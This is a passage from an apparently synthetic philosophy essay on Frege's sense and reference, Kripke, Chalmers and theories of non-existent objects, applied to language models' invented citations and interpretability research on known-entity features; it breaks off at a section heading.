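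Cappelen and Dever's comparison with a banknote suggests a further limit. If content depends on a system's surroundings and history, a tool that examined only the system's activity could not find that content, just as a chemist could not find a banknote's value by analysing the paper. In practice, the tool has some of this information because it has learned from human text how words relate to the world. It may therefore describe an unfamiliar state in familiar terms because it has no others. A fluent English sentence about the agent's beliefs is most likely to mislead when the agent's states match no human concept. In those cases, a test of behaviour is a better guide than how plausible the sentence sounds.

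## Frege on sense, reference and thoughts

A log of the coding agent's beliefs would have to record exactly what the agent believes, not just which file each belief is about. Suppose the dates file is the longest in the project, but the agent has never compared the files' lengths. It may believe that the fault is in the dates file without believing that it is in the longest file. If someone tells the agent to leave the longest file alone, it may still edit the dates file.

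A sentence expresses something that people can prove, doubt or draw conclusions from, and Frege gave the classic account of what that is. He was a German mathematician who needed such an account because he was trying to show that arithmetic is part of logic. He set it out mainly in "On Sense and Reference" (1892) and, late in life, in *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought", 1918).

### Why "a = b" can be news

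The 1892 essay begins with a puzzle about identity:

1. "The morning star is the morning star" has the form a = a. Anyone who understands it can tell that it is true without looking at the sky.
2. "The morning star is the evening star" has the form a = b. It is also true, but astronomers had to discover it.
3. So people can learn something from a = b that they could not learn from a = a.
4. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both stand for Venus. If an expression contributed only the thing it stands for, a = a and a = b would mean the same.
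5. So an expression must contribute something else as well.

Frege called this further element the expression's sense. "The morning star" presents Venus as something bright in the sky before sunrise, and "the evening star" presents it as something bright after sunset, so the two expressions have the same reference but different senses.

One could try to avoid this conclusion by treating a = b as a claim about words, namely that "a" and "b" name the same thing. Frege held this view in 1879. He gave it up because people can use any sign for anything, so a fact about which signs they use is only a fact about their habits, whereas the astronomers discovered a fact about the sky.

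He also gave an example from geometry, in which lines a, b and c connect each corner of a triangle to the middle of the opposite side. All three lines cross at a single point, so "the point where a and b cross" and "the point where b and c cross" have the same reference. Knowing this requires a proof but no observation, so people can discover some informative identities just by thinking.

Similarly, someone who reads "The morning star is Venus" in the language model's answer can learn something that "Venus is Venus" would not teach them.

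### Truth values and belief reports

Frege applied the distinction to whole sentences too. He called the sense of a complete sentence a thought. To find a sentence's reference, he asked what stays the same when we replace one part of the sentence with another that has the same reference. If we replace "the morning star" with "the evening star" in "The morning star is a body lit by the Sun", the thought changes, because someone who doesn't know that both phrases refer to the same planet might accept the original sentence and reject the new one. The sentence's truth value, meaning whether it is true or false, stays the same. Frege concluded that the reference of a sentence is its truth value.

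Treating a sentence's truth value as its reference has the odd result that all true sentences refer to the same thing, which Frege called the True. Chalmers (2002) finds this counterintuitive in *On Sense and Intension* and avoids it by using the technical term "extension", which covers the object a name stands for and, by stipulation, the truth value of a sentence. Frege's argument that sentences refer to truth values also has a gap, because the situation of Venus being lit by the Sun stays the same too when one name for Venus replaces another. He needed a further reason to choose the truth value over the situation.

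Belief reports seem to be an exception to the rule that replacing a name with another that has the same reference preserves truth value. Ava believes that Hesperus is shining but not that Phosphorus is. Frege's solution was that words after "believes that" refer to their usual sense instead of their usual reference. He called this their indirect reference. Similarly, in "'Hesperus' has eight letters", the quoted name refers to a word, not a planet.

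On this account, the report about Ava relates her to a thought, and "Hesperus" refers to part of that thought. "Phosphorus" would refer to a different sense, so the two words do not have the same reference there, and the report is not an exception to the rule.

One drawback of Frege's account is that a word's reference depends on where it stands in a sentence. In "Ben believes that Ava believes that Hesperus is shining", the name "Hesperus" seems to need another sense, one that presents its ordinary sense, and each further "believes that" would require one more. Davidson objected that nobody could learn a language in which each word had infinitely many senses. Defenders of Frege have looked for ways to stop the series, for example by letting a word refer to its ordinary sense however many times "believes that" comes before it.

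### The principles

Four principles make up the core of the theory:

- **Sense determines reference.** Expressions with the same sense have the same reference, though expressions with the same reference can differ in sense.
- **The sense of a whole depends on the senses of its parts** and on how they fit together. The same holds for reference.
- **The reference of a sentence is its truth value.**
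- **Two sentences differ in sense if a rational person who understands both can accept one and doubt the other.**

Chalmers points out that "sense determines reference" is ambiguous: sense could determine reference alone or together with the facts. The second reading is more plausible. On the first, any two possible expressions with the same sense would have to refer to the same thing. But a sentence such as "There are 90 chemical elements that occur in nature" is true partly because of how nature is, and nobody could work out that it is true from its sense alone. Similarly, "the morning star" refers to Venus because of what the phrase means and because Venus is what shines in the morning sky.

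The principle about wholes and parts explains how people can understand sentences they have never met. Someone who knows the senses of a few thousand words and some ways of combining them can express and understand an enormous number of thoughts.

Frege illustrates the criterion of difference with a story about a doctor called Gustav Lauben. Herbert Garner knows only when and where Gustav Lauben was born. Leo Peter knows him as the only doctor living at a certain address. Suppose that "Gustav Lauben" has the sense Garner gives it and "Dr Lauben" has the sense Peter gives it. A false report might lead Garner to accept "Dr Lauben is wounded" and reject "Gustav Lauben is wounded". He isn't being irrational, since he can't tell from what he knows that both names refer to the same man. The two sentences therefore express different thoughts, although they must have the same truth value.

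The criterion depends heavily on what "understands" means. "Lawyer" and "attorney" plausibly have the same sense, but a person might use both words competently and still wonder whether every attorney is a lawyer. If that person understands both words, the criterion implies that the words differ in sense, and hardly any two words will count as synonyms. If the person doesn't understand them, we need a standard of understanding that doesn't already assume which words are synonyms. Sterrett, in *How Many Thoughts Can Fit in the Form of a Proposition?*, argues that Frege eventually thought that, ideally, each thought would have exactly one sentence to express it. In such a language, no two sentences would express the same thought, so nobody could accept one and reject the other.

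Frege held that sentences can differ in wording or form and still express the same thought. German has a neutral word for a horse, "Pferd", as well as "Ross", closer to "steed", and "Mähre", closer to "nag". In Frege's view, the choice between them affects the mood of a sentence but not the thought, which is what is true or false. He said the same of "but" and "and", since "but" only hints at a contrast. A yes-or-no question also contains the same thought as the matching statement. Someone who asks whether the morning star is Venus already has the thought in mind and wants to know whether it is true.

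Frege distinguished grasping a thought, judging that it is true, and asserting it. An actor who announces on stage that the house is on fire expresses a thought but asserts nothing. A printed statement can also express a thought that nobody has judged to be true, so a language model's use of declarative sentences doesn't show that the model has judged anything.

### The view through the telescope

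Frege distinguished a sense from a mental image by describing someone looking at the Moon through a telescope. The Moon corresponds to the reference, the image that the lens casts inside the telescope corresponds to the sense, and the image on the observer's retina corresponds to what Frege called an idea. The image in the telescope shows the Moon from only one position, but anyone who comes to the eyepiece can use it, while each observer has their own retinal image.

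A sense is partial, like an idea, but many people can share it. One person may associate "the morning star" with a winter walk to school and another with a diagram in a textbook, and they can still understand the phrase in the same way. Frege's comparison of a sense to the image inside a telescope is imperfect, because somebody has to build the telescope before there is an image, and Frege did not think that anybody had to make a sense.

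In 1918 Frege listed four marks of ideas, which for him included sensations, feelings, moods and wishes as well as images. Nobody can see or touch an idea. A person has ideas, as part of the content of their consciousness. An idea needs an owner, because there can't be a pain that nobody feels. And each idea has only one owner. Frege imagined walking through a meadow with a colour-blind friend and picking a strawberry. They see the same strawberry, but each has their own impression of its colour. Nobody can compare the two impressions, because both would have to be in one consciousness.

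### Why logic is not psychology

Frege held that logic seeks the laws of truth, not the laws by which people take things to be true. Throughout his career he opposed psychologism, the view of many of his contemporaries that the laws of logic describe how people think. He argued that superstitions have causes just as knowledge does, and that people come to believe falsehoods and truths by the same psychological laws. Explaining how someone came to believe a theorem can therefore never take the place of proving it.

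The same point applies to machines. The network that adds modulo 113 should answer 12 when given 68 + 57, since 125 − 113 = 12. If a faulty chip makes it answer 5, we can explain that answer from a complete record of its activity, just as we can explain the answer 12 from a record of the working network. We need arithmetic to determine which answer is right.

Frege's main argument that thoughts are not ideas uses Pythagoras's theorem. Suppose the thought that the theorem expresses were an idea. Each idea has only one owner, so your theorem and mine would be two different things. If I called mine true and you called yours false, we wouldn't be disagreeing, just as two people don't disagree about whether a hundred-mark note is genuine if each means the note in their own pocket. Nor could many people work on the same science together. But people do share a science and contradict one another,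 so thoughts are not ideas.

Thoughts aren't physical things either, because nobody can see or touch them. Frege concluded that we must recognise a "third realm" besides the outer world of things and the inner world of ideas. In his view, the Pythagorean theorem is timelessly true, whether or not anyone believes it. It was true before anyone discovered it, just as a planet exists before anyone sees it. Frege also equated facts with true thoughts, so on his view scientists who discover facts are discovering thoughts.

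Frege held that a thought's truth value never changes. The sentence "This tree has green leaves" may be true in June and false in December, but the words alone don't express a complete thought, because the time of speaking helps determine which thought is expressed. Someone who uses the sentence in December expresses a different thought, and the June thought remains true forever. For the same reason, to express the same thought today that you expressed yesterday using the word "today", you have to say "yesterday".

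The argument from Pythagoras's theorem works well against the claim that thoughts are private, but it gives less support to a third realm. Two people can have the same blood group, but that doesn't show that blood groups are timeless. Perhaps a thought is likewise a kind of mental state that many people can be in. Frege would object that the theorem was true before there were any mental states. His opponent can answer that the sides of triangles already stood in the relation the theorem describes, and that this doesn't require a thought to have existed as well.

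Thoughts about oneself create a difficulty for Frege's own theory. He held that each person is given to himself in a way in which he is given to nobody else. When Dr Lauben thinks of himself in this way and thinks that he is wounded, only he can grasp the thought. To tell other people, he has to use "I" in another sense, such as "the person who is speaking to you now". So at least one kind of thought can't be shared, although Frege had argued that thoughts aren't ideas because people can share them. He could say that Lauben's thought still doesn't need an owner to exist, but his example of the Pythagorean theorem doesn't support that claim.

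If Frege was right, no mind, brain or machine makes content. This removes one obstacle for AI, Searle's claim that brains have causal powers that produce meaning and that programs lack them. On Frege's view, when an astronomer says that the morning star is Venus and a language model prints the same English sentence, the sentence expresses a single thought that neither of them created. That thought doesn't consist of mental images, so it is the same thought whether or not the machine has any.

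However, an almanac can also express this thought without thinking it. Frege held that grasping a thought requires a thinker, and that something in the thinker's consciousness must aim at the thought. If he was right, an unconscious machine could print true sentences indefinitely without thinking any of the thoughts they express. But his theory of what thoughts are doesn't depend on this claim about how people grasp them.

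### Kripke against descriptions

Frege never fully explained what a sense is. He sometimes used a description to specify the sense of a name. For example, he said that someone might take the sense of "Aristotle" to be "the pupil of Plato and teacher of Alexander the Great". He accepted that other people might attach a different sense to the name, though he regarded this variation as a defect of ordinary language. Many later philosophers took him to hold that a name means the same as some description its user has in mind.

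Kripke attacked this view in lectures he gave in 1970. Chalmers separates two of his arguments, one of which is about what might have been. If Aristotle had died as a baby, he would not have been the teacher of Alexander, but he would still have been Aristotle. According to Kripke, a name refers to the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists, while a description refers to whatever fits it in each situation.

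The other argument is about what speakers know. Suppose all that someone can say about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Now suppose that Gödel stole the proof from an unknown man called Schmidt and published it. If "Gödel" meant "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", the speaker would have been talking about Schmidt. But the speaker seems to have been saying something false about Gödel. Many people also know nothing about Richard Feynman except that he was a famous physicist. That description fits many others, but people who know only this still refer to Feynman when they use his name. Kripke thought a name's reference depends on its history and not on a description in the speaker's head.

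Neo-Fregeans reply that Frege didn't need descriptions. According to the encyclopedia article *Sense and reference*, the neo-Fregeans John McDowell and Gareth Evans thought that Frege's apparent support for descriptions rests on a few imprecise and perhaps offhand remarks. The distinction between sense and reference is still useful without descriptions. For example, someone watching Venus at dawn can think of it as "that star" because they are keeping their eyes on it. They don't have to describe it to themselves, and nearly all their beliefs about it may be false. But this is still only one way of thinking of Venus, because they can wonder whether that star is the one they saw last night.

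This reply answers Kripke's objection to descriptions and keeps the solution to the puzzle about identity. It helps less with Feynman, because most people who use his name have never seen him. A neo-Fregean has to say that these speakers think of him through other people's use of his name, which is close to Kripke's view.

### Chalmers's epistemic intensions

Chalmers also rejects the idea that every sense is a description. Nobody has found a description that exactly captures what we mean by "knowledge", for instance, but people can usually tell whether someone in a story knows something. He proposes that a sense is a rule that gives an expression's extension for each way the world might turn out. A speaker can follow such a rule without being able to put it into words.

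Chalmers calls a completely specific way the world might be, as far as anyone can know without experience, a scenario. An expression's epistemic intension is a function that takes each scenario to the expression's extension if that scenario is actual. For a sentence S and a scenario W with a complete description D, the rule is:

S is true at W if and only if "if D, then S" is a priori
S is false at W if and only if "if D, then not S" is a priori

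A conditional is a priori if someone could know it by ideal reasoning alone. If neither conditional is a priori, the value of S at W is indeterminate. D must not settle the matter trivially, for example by containing the words "Hesperus is Phosphorus". It must describe things like where the planets are and how the sky looks.

The table evaluates "the morning star" and "the evening star" in three scenarios.

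| What shines brightest in the sky | "the morning star" | "the evening star" | "The morning star is the evening star" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus in the morning and in the evening (the actual world) | Venus | Venus | true |
| Neptune in the morning, Jupiter in the evening | Neptune | Jupiter | false |
| Venus in the morning, Mars in the evening | Venus | Mars | false |

In the actual world both phrases refer to Venus, so the identity is true. But the phrases have different extensions in other scenarios, and nobody can rule those scenarios out without looking at the sky, so the identity is informative. "The morning star is the morning star" is true in every scenario where there is a morning star, so it gives no information about which of those scenarios is actual. On this account, sense and the facts together determine reference, which is the more plausible reading of Frege's first principle.

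Chalmers can also explain Kripke's point about what might have been. If we find out that Mars is what people have been seeing in the evening, we should conclude that Hesperus is Mars. But given that Hesperus is in fact Venus, we should say it would still have been Venus if a comet had knocked Venus off course and Mars had taken its place in the evening sky. So we can consider a single situation in two ways, as a hypothesis about how things are or as a way things could have been. Chalmers gives every expression a second function, its subjunctive intension, for situations considered in the second way. "Hesperus" and "the evening star" have roughly the same epistemic intension but different subjunctive intensions.

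He answers the Gödel example by appealing to Kripke's own use of it. Kripke describes a scenario and asks what "Gödel" would refer to if the scenario were actual, and we answer that it would refer to the man who published the proof. Our ability to answer shows that "Gödel" has an epistemic intension, though a different one from that of "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". In the Feynman case, a speaker with enough information about the world could identify the right man from how other people use the name.

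This reply is effective, but it makes epistemic intensions very easy to attribute, because Chalmers can treat whatever we say about a new example as a further value of the function. The function then records our judgments about reference without explaining what in us produces them. A critic who accepts Kripke's account can say that the speaker's judgments are only opinions about reference, and that the history of the name fixes it.

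Chalmers's version also departs from Frege on some points, as he acknowledges. "59 + 46" and "105" have the same extension in every scenario, because ideal reasoning can establish that they are equal. They therefore have the same epistemic intension, even though a rational person could understand both without knowing that they are equal. The same is true of the two descriptions of the point in Frege's triangle. Epistemic intensions thus fail Frege's criterion of difference in the cases he cared about most as a mathematician. His criterion is a better guide to what non-ideal reasoners, human or artificial, will accept.

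The other departure concerns words such as "I" and "now". Chalmers handles them by marking a person and a time at the centre of each scenario, so "It is raining here now" has the same epistemic intension whenever anyone says it, although it is true on some days and false on others. Frege would not have accepted this, because he held that a thought is true or false once and for all. Chalmers also has to give up Frege's account of belief reports. The epistemic intension of "I am British" concerns whoever is at the centre. If "John believes that I am British" related John to that intension, it would mean that John believes he himself is British.

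Frege wanted thoughts both to capture how things seem to a particular thinker and to be true or false independently of any thinker. Chalmers uses a different function for each role, and words like "I" suggest that he was right to separate the two. Like Frege, he allows for expressions that have a sense but refer to nothing. If it turned out that no bright object ever appeared before sunrise, the same rule that now gives "the morning star" Venus as its extension would give it no extension. Evans and McDowell thought that Frege's talk of sense without reference was inconsistent.

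## Thoughts about things that do not exist

Frege's own example of a sense without a reference was a line about Odysseus, the hero of Homer's epic, being set ashore at Ithaca while sound asleep. People understand the line, so the name "Odysseus" has a sense, but it probably refers to nobody. It is hard to explain how anyone can think about a man who never lived. Kriegel (2007), in *Intentional Inexistence and Phenomenal Intentionality*, sets out the difficulty as three claims that can't all be true:

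1. One can represent things that do not exist.
2. One cannot stand in a relation to something that does not exist.
3. Representing something consists, at least partly, in standing in a relation to it.

Three claims about thought are each plausible, but they cannot all be true. The first is that people can think about things that do not exist, such as Bigfoot, the ape-like monster of North American legend. The second is that nothing can be related to something that does not exist. Nobody has ever kicked a dragon, for example, because dragons do not exist. The third is that thinking about something is a way of being related to it, as someone seems to be related to their mother when they think of her. Every account of intentionality has to reject at least one of these claims, and the accounts differ over which.

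### Objects in the mind and objects without existence

People who search the forest for Bigfoot are not looking for an idea, and believers in Poseidon do not believe in an idea. This counts against the view that people never represent what doesn't exist, and that someone who thinks of Bigfoot is really thinking of something in their own mind. Brentano's 1874 phrase about an object existing within the mental act suggests this view, although he was writing about colours and sounds. Kriegel adds that the view still leaves people representing what doesn't exist, because the searchers at least seem to themselves to be thinking of a large animal, and seeming to think of something is also a way of representing it.

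Brentano later held that only the thinker has to exist, not the thing thought about. In support, he pointed out that someone who correctly denies that a thing exists is thinking about something that does not exist. Gow (2023), in *Intentionality as intentional inexistence*, argues that Brentano's idea of intentional inexistence can still distinguish the mental from the physical, but only if we don't treat it as a relation.

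Brentano's follower Alexius Meinong kept the relation and allowed it to hold between a thinker and an object that does not exist. In his view, for any group of properties there is an object that has them. The fountain of youth, for example, is a fountain whose water gives everlasting life, but the fountain does not exist. This makes some difficult sentences easy to interpret. "Pegasus does not exist" is about Pegasus and is true. "The Greeks worshipped Zeus" is also true, and it follows that there was something they worshipped.

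Russell objected that Meinong's theory includes objects such as the round square, which breaks the laws of geometry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two later versions that try to avoid this problem. Terence Parsons distinguishes ordinary properties, such as being golden, from special ones, such as existing, and says that only ordinary properties determine which object something is. Adding "existing" to the description of a golden mountain therefore doesn't make one exist. Edward Zalta says that Zeus exists, but as an abstract object. Zeus "encodes" the property of being a god, roughly as a character sketch contains a character's traits, rather than having it in the way that Athens has the property of being a city.

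Kriegel objects that if thinking of something non-existent is a relation to it, then intentionality is the only relation that doesn't require the things it relates to exist. "Lions are smaller than dragons" plausibly means that if there were dragons, lions would be smaller than them, so it needn't describe a relation to non-existent things. "You are thinking of dragons" can't be explained this way, because it describes what you are doing now, not what you would do if there were dragons.

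### Frege's answer and what it costs

On Frege's view, someone who thinks that Odysseus came ashore asleep is related to a thought, which exists even if he never did, because it contains the sense of "Odysseus" and not the man. Frege therefore denies that a thinker must be related to a thing to represent it, since grasping a sense is enough.

A thought about Odysseus is not about the sense of the name "Odysseus". Someone who wonders whether Odysseus was tall isn't wondering whether a sense was tall. If Odysseus never existed, the thought seems to be about a man, but there is no man it is about. Reports of what someone says or believes are the exception, since the name in "Ava believes that Odysseus came ashore asleep" refers to its usual sense. The report can therefore be true even if Odysseus never existed, but it is about the sense in a way that Ava's own thought is not.

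For Frege, a sentence's truth value depends on what its parts refer to, so a sentence with a part that refers to nothing has no truth value. "Odysseus came ashore asleep" is therefore neither true nor false, and neither is "Odysseus did not come ashore asleep". Frege didn't mind this in poetry, where he thought people care about the sound of the words and the images and feelings they arouse, not about truth.

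On Frege's account, a sentence is normally neither true nor false if a name in it refers to nothing. This is harder to accept for "The Greeks worshipped Zeus", which seems to be a plain historical truth even though "Zeus" refers to nothing. One could reply that "worshipped", like "believes that", makes the name refer to its sense, but then the sentence would mean that the Greeks worshipped a sense.

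Russell's theory of descriptions gives every such sentence a truth value. He analysed "the F is G" as:

∃x (Fx & ∀y (Fy → y = x) & Gx)

On this analysis, "The F is G" means that exactly one thing is F, and it is G. If "Pegasus" is short for "the winged horse of Greek legend", then "Pegasus is white" is false because there is no such horse. "Pegasus does not exist" is true because it only denies that there is exactly one such horse. But "The Greeks worshipped Zeus" now seems false, which is no better than having no truth value. Kripke's arguments against treating names as descriptions also apply.

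### Evans on names without bearers

Evans thought Frege should not have allowed names like "Odysseus" a sense. If a sense is a way of presenting an object, it is hard to see what sense a name could have when there is no object to present. He held that many names, which he called Russellian, have no significance unless they have a bearer. A sentence with an empty Russellian name expresses only an apparent thought, and someone who seems to be thinking it is mistaken.

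Evans found support for his view in an unpublished text of 1897 in which Frege wrote of "mock thoughts". Fitch and Nelson (2013), in *Evans on Frege*, reply that Frege discusses William Tell, the legendary Swiss archer, in the same passage and says of his name that "we cannot deny it a sense". A footnote to the passage also suggests that a report of what someone believes about Tell can be true, which would be impossible if there were no thought for the person to believe. Evans's view is therefore hard to defend as an interpretation of Frege.

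The Russellian view may still be right about names. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in Uranus's orbit that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and worked out where to look. Observers found Neptune there in 1846. In 1859 he explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but the planet he proposed, later called Vulcan, does not exist. If both names are Russellian, Le Verrier had thoughts about Neptune but only seemed to have thoughts about Vulcan, although his reasoning was much the same in both cases. Kriegel finds it unbelievable that people could try to have a thought, seem to themselves to have it, and fail.

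But Evans did not have to say this about Vulcan. As Sainsbury explains in *Names in free logical truth theory*, Evans also recognised descriptive names, which people introduce with a description and can understand even if nothing fits it. His example was "Julius", which he introduced as the name of whoever invented the zip. "Vulcan", as a name for the planet disturbing Mercury, seems to be one of these. Evans's denial of sense is more plausible for names that people think they learned through contact with the bearer, such as the name of a neighbour who turns out to be a hallucination.

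### Representing without a relation

Kriegel agrees with Frege that representing something doesn't require a relation to it, but he doesn't posit a relation to a sense instead. In "Jim walks slowly", the word "slowly" describes how Jim walks and doesn't relate him to an object called slowness. Kriegel suggests that someone who thinks of Bigfoot is similarly thinking in a certain way, "Bigfoot-wise", which doesn't require Bigfoot to exist.

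He admits that rewording a sentence doesn't explain anything by itself. The shape of the printed word "Bigfoot" doesn't make it represent a monster, since some future language could use the same word for New York City. He therefore applies his account only to conscious states, and says that everything else gets its content from its relations to conscious states. He imagines a more extreme version of the brain in a vat, in which a soul in otherwise empty space has, by luck, the same experiences as you. When it visualises a camel, its experience is about a camel, although there is nothing for it to be related to.

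Laird Addis (2005), in *The Necessity and Nature of Mental Content*, offers an argument that doesn't depend on such an odd case. Suppose two people are alike except that one is thinking of mermaids and the other of unicorns. They give different answers when asked what they are thinking about. Mermaids and unicorns don't exist, so they can't cause this difference, and the people themselves must differ in some way. The argument is convincing, but it shows only that the two thoughts have different vehicles, which is less than Kriegel needs. Addis accepts that a further argument is needed to show that such differences are signs of mermaids or unicorns by their own nature.

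Frank Jackson raised an objection to theories like Kriegel's. Someone who sees a white rectangle and a purple circle has a different experience from someone who sees a white circle and a purple rectangle. But if seeing is only seeing in certain ways, both people see whitely, purply, rectangularly and circularly, so these theories miss the difference between them. Kriegel replies that representing purple-rectangle-wise is a specific way of representing rectangle-wise, as being a strawberry is a specific way of being a berry. We can infer that a strawberry is a berry without treating it as a combination of a straw and a berry.

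In *Relational vs Adverbial Conceptions of Phenomenal Intentionality*, Bourget defends the view that someone who thinks of a dragon is related to the property of being a dragon, or to a possible state of affairs in which there is one. These exist even though dragons don't. Kriegel had objected that a thought of a dragon seems to be about a beast in space and time, not an abstract entity. Bourget replies that only a concrete thing could have the property of being a dragon at a certain place now, so a thinker related to that property thereby represents a concrete dragon. Frege would answer the objection in much the same way, by separating what a thought contains from what it is about.

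Bourget's view also gives a simple account of truth, on which an experience is true if the state of affairs it relates someone to is a fact. If content is instead a feature of someone's mind, it is less clear how it could place any condition on the world. Mendelovici, who holds a non-relational view of this kind, suggests that a content is true if something distinct from it matches the features by which we recognise it. Bourget objects that two people's experiences with the same content would match each other, so each would make the other true even if both people were hallucinating.

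Bourget and Mendelovici set out their disagreement as a dialogue in *Is Intentionality a Relation?* (2024). The relational side may have to accept properties that nothing has. Being a dragon is perhaps a combination of properties that things do have, such as having wings and breathing. But redness seems to be simple, and if nothing is red quite as experience presents it, then on the relational view redness exists outside space and time with no instances. The relational side answers that we should believe in whatever best explains intentionality. The other side asks how a relation to something outside space and time could make anyone aware of it.

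Frege's objection to treating thoughts as ideas also applies to the non-relational view, because that view makes contents features of individual minds. Its supporters reply that people can disagree about a theorem as long as their contents are of the same type. Having the same type of content is enough to explain their disagreement, so the objection about truth is stronger.

### Nothing to track

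Tracking theories explain representation by a relation between a state and what it represents, so they seem to depend on the claim that Frege and Kriegel reject. Kriegel concludes that this way of naturalizing intentionality "may be fatally flawed".

Thoughts of unicorns pose a difficulty that ordinary false alarms do not. A frog's visual state gets its function from earlier occasions when there was food, but no unicorn has ever caused a thought of a unicorn or helped to give it a function.

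A tracking theorist can say that the concept of a unicorn is made up of concepts of horses and horns, each of which tracks something real. Fodor instead appealed to the lawful link that his theory requires between the property of being a unicorn and thoughts of unicorns. This link might hold even if there are no unicorns, in that unicorns would cause such thoughts if they existed. But it is hard to say what makes this true of creatures that nobody has encountered.

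Vulcan shows why a tracking theory needs to build some contents out of others. The oddity in Mercury's orbit caused Le Verrier's thoughts about Vulcan. If his thoughts represented that oddity, they were about something real, and he made no mistake in believing that it existed. To explain his mistake, the theorist has to say that Le Verrier combined concepts that track planets, orbits and Mercury into the concept of a planet inside Mercury's orbit. This is close to Russell's account and shares its problems with names, but it means that Kriegel's verdict is too harsh, because tracking theories can explain thoughts of non-existent things if they can explain how simple contents combine. They still have no obvious way to explain a simple concept of something that never existed.

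### A book that was never written

Suppose someone asks a language model for reading on ancient astronomy, and the model outputs "*The Morning Star and the Harvest* appeared in 1974". The output lists a real historian as the author, but no one has written a book with that title. We assume for now that the sentence means what it would if a person had written it. The table gives each view's account of the sentence.

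| View | What the sentence is about | Its status |
|---|---|---|
| Object in the mind | Something in the mind of whoever thinks of the book | False, since no mental object appeared in print |
| Meinong | A book that doesn't exist | True, if appearing in 1974 is one of the book's properties |
| Zalta | An abstract object | False, although the object encodes appearing in 1974 |
| Russell | No particular book | False |
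| Frege | No book, though the title has a sense | Neither true nor false |
| Evans, if the title is a Russellian name | No book | Empty, since it expresses no thought |
| Kriegel | No existing book, though readers think of one "book-wise" | False, if accuracy requires a real book |
| Bourget | No existing book, though readers are related to the property of being such a book | False |
| Tracking theory | No book, though parts of the sentence may track books and dates | False if the parts combine into a description, otherwise empty |

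Suppose a model says that a certain book appeared in 1974, and the book does not exist. Most people would call the sentence false, and Meinong's original theory has the most trouble explaining why. If the model's answer determines which non-existent book is in question, then on this theory the book did appear in 1974, because the model said so. Zalta avoids this result by distinguishing the properties an object has from those it encodes, so the book can encode the property of appearing in 1974 without having it.

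Frege can't call the sentence false, but he can say that it falsely presupposes that a book with this title exists. So on his view too, a librarian who complains that the model gave wrong information is right. Evans could also treat the title as a descriptive name for the book with that title by that historian. The sentence would then express a thought, and in one common kind of free logic (logic that allows names without bearers), it would be false.

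Now suppose that, by coincidence, the historian did privately print a book with this title in 1974, and no trace of it reached the model's training data. If the title is short for a description, the model's sentence is about that book and is true, though only by luck. If reference requires a causal or historical link to the thing named, the sentence isn't about any book, because it has no such link to this one.

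An invented title can also spread. *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names* (Sainsbury, 2025) discusses someone who joins a pub conversation about a certain Louis and starts using the name as the others do. The newcomer refers to whoever the others were referring to, or to nobody if they were referring to nobody. By the same reasoning, a student who copies the title from the model's answer into an essay doesn't make it refer to anything, however many people later cite the essay.

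### How a model separates known from unknown names

A language model can sometimes detect that a name is unfamiliar. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. It looks for features in the model and traces how some strengthen or suppress others. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that responds to a recognisable kind of input or helps produce a recognisable kind of output.

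When a user asks the model a question, features that lead it to say it can't answer are active by default. A familiar name activates other features, which the researchers labelled "known answer", and these suppress the default. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model claimed that he played chess. This is good evidence that the features help cause the model's answers.

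The mechanism misfires when a name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous image recognition paper by other people. According to the researchers, his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, and the model then produced a plausible title. This paper exists, so every view is compatible with saying that the model's sentence was about a real paper and was false. The same failure could produce the title of a paper that nobody wrote, and then the views would differ in the ways the table shows.

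In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 models. Some directions in the models' internal activity respond to names of things the model can recall facts about, and others respond to names of things it can't. Strengthening the first kind could make a chat model invent facts about unfamiliar things, while strengthening the second could make it refuse to answer questions about familiar ones. They found these directions using the version of the model from before chat training, which suggests that chat training put an existing distinction to a new use.

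Neither mechanism distinguishes things that exist from things that don't. Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude to name a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team who has published several, and it said it could not confidently name one. Sherlock Holmes is presumably very familiar to any large model. A state that tracks familiarity would therefore treat Holmes as known and Batson as unknown, even though only Batson exists.

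This lets tracking theorists say more about invented citations. If training preserved the "known answer" features because they helped the model answer only when it had the answer, then their function is to track whether the model has the answer. When they are active and the model has no answer, they misrepresent the model's knowledge, much as a frog's state misrepresents a pellet as food. The error is the same whether the title the model then gives belongs to another author's paper or to no paper.

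## Whether a language model's internal states can do the work of senses

Searle and Frege both start from the fact that a person can think of one thing, such as Venus, in two ways without realising that it is the same thing. Searle argued that only consciousness could explain this. For Frege, two sentences differ in sense if a rational person who understands both can accept one and doubt the other. This criterion doesn't involve consciousness. So if an unconscious system can accept, doubt and reason, it may be able to think of Venus in two ways by Frege's standard, though not by Searle's.

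### Accepting and doubting without consciousness

The coding agent with the faulty calendar looks like a simple case. It accepts that the fault is in the dates file and has no view on whether the fault is in the longest file. Suppose it then counts the lines in every file and finds that the dates file is the longest. It now accepts both claims, and if someone has told it to leave the longest file alone, it stops and asks for permission. Before the count, the two descriptions of the file led to different actions. None of this requires the agent to be conscious.

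The account requires the agent to accept things. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that language models have internal states that represent the world, and examines whether any of these states are beliefs. Not every representation is a belief, since people also imagine and hope. A belief is supposed to be true, so a false belief is defective in a way that a false daydream isn't. The paper argues that it doesn't settle the question to say that a model knows the capital of France and that knowledge is a kind of belief, because someone who doubts that models have beliefs will also deny that they have knowledge.

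*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a single set of supposed beliefs predicts a model's various outputs. Such a set predicts the outputs of highly capable models well and those of early models less well. The tests covered one-off decisions, not long tasks, and a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. But Frege's criterion can be applied with this predictive notion of acceptance, because the criterion depends on how a thinker's attitudes to two sentences can differ.

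Frege's thinker is rational and understands both sentences, so the thinker's information must leave room for doubt about whether the two names stand for one thing. Treating the names differently is not enough, since a simple database can do that, and a program may answer differently because of a spelling mistake in one question. The agent's information leaves room for this doubt before it counts the lines, because nothing it has read so far shows which file is the longest.

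### Schüle's eight properties

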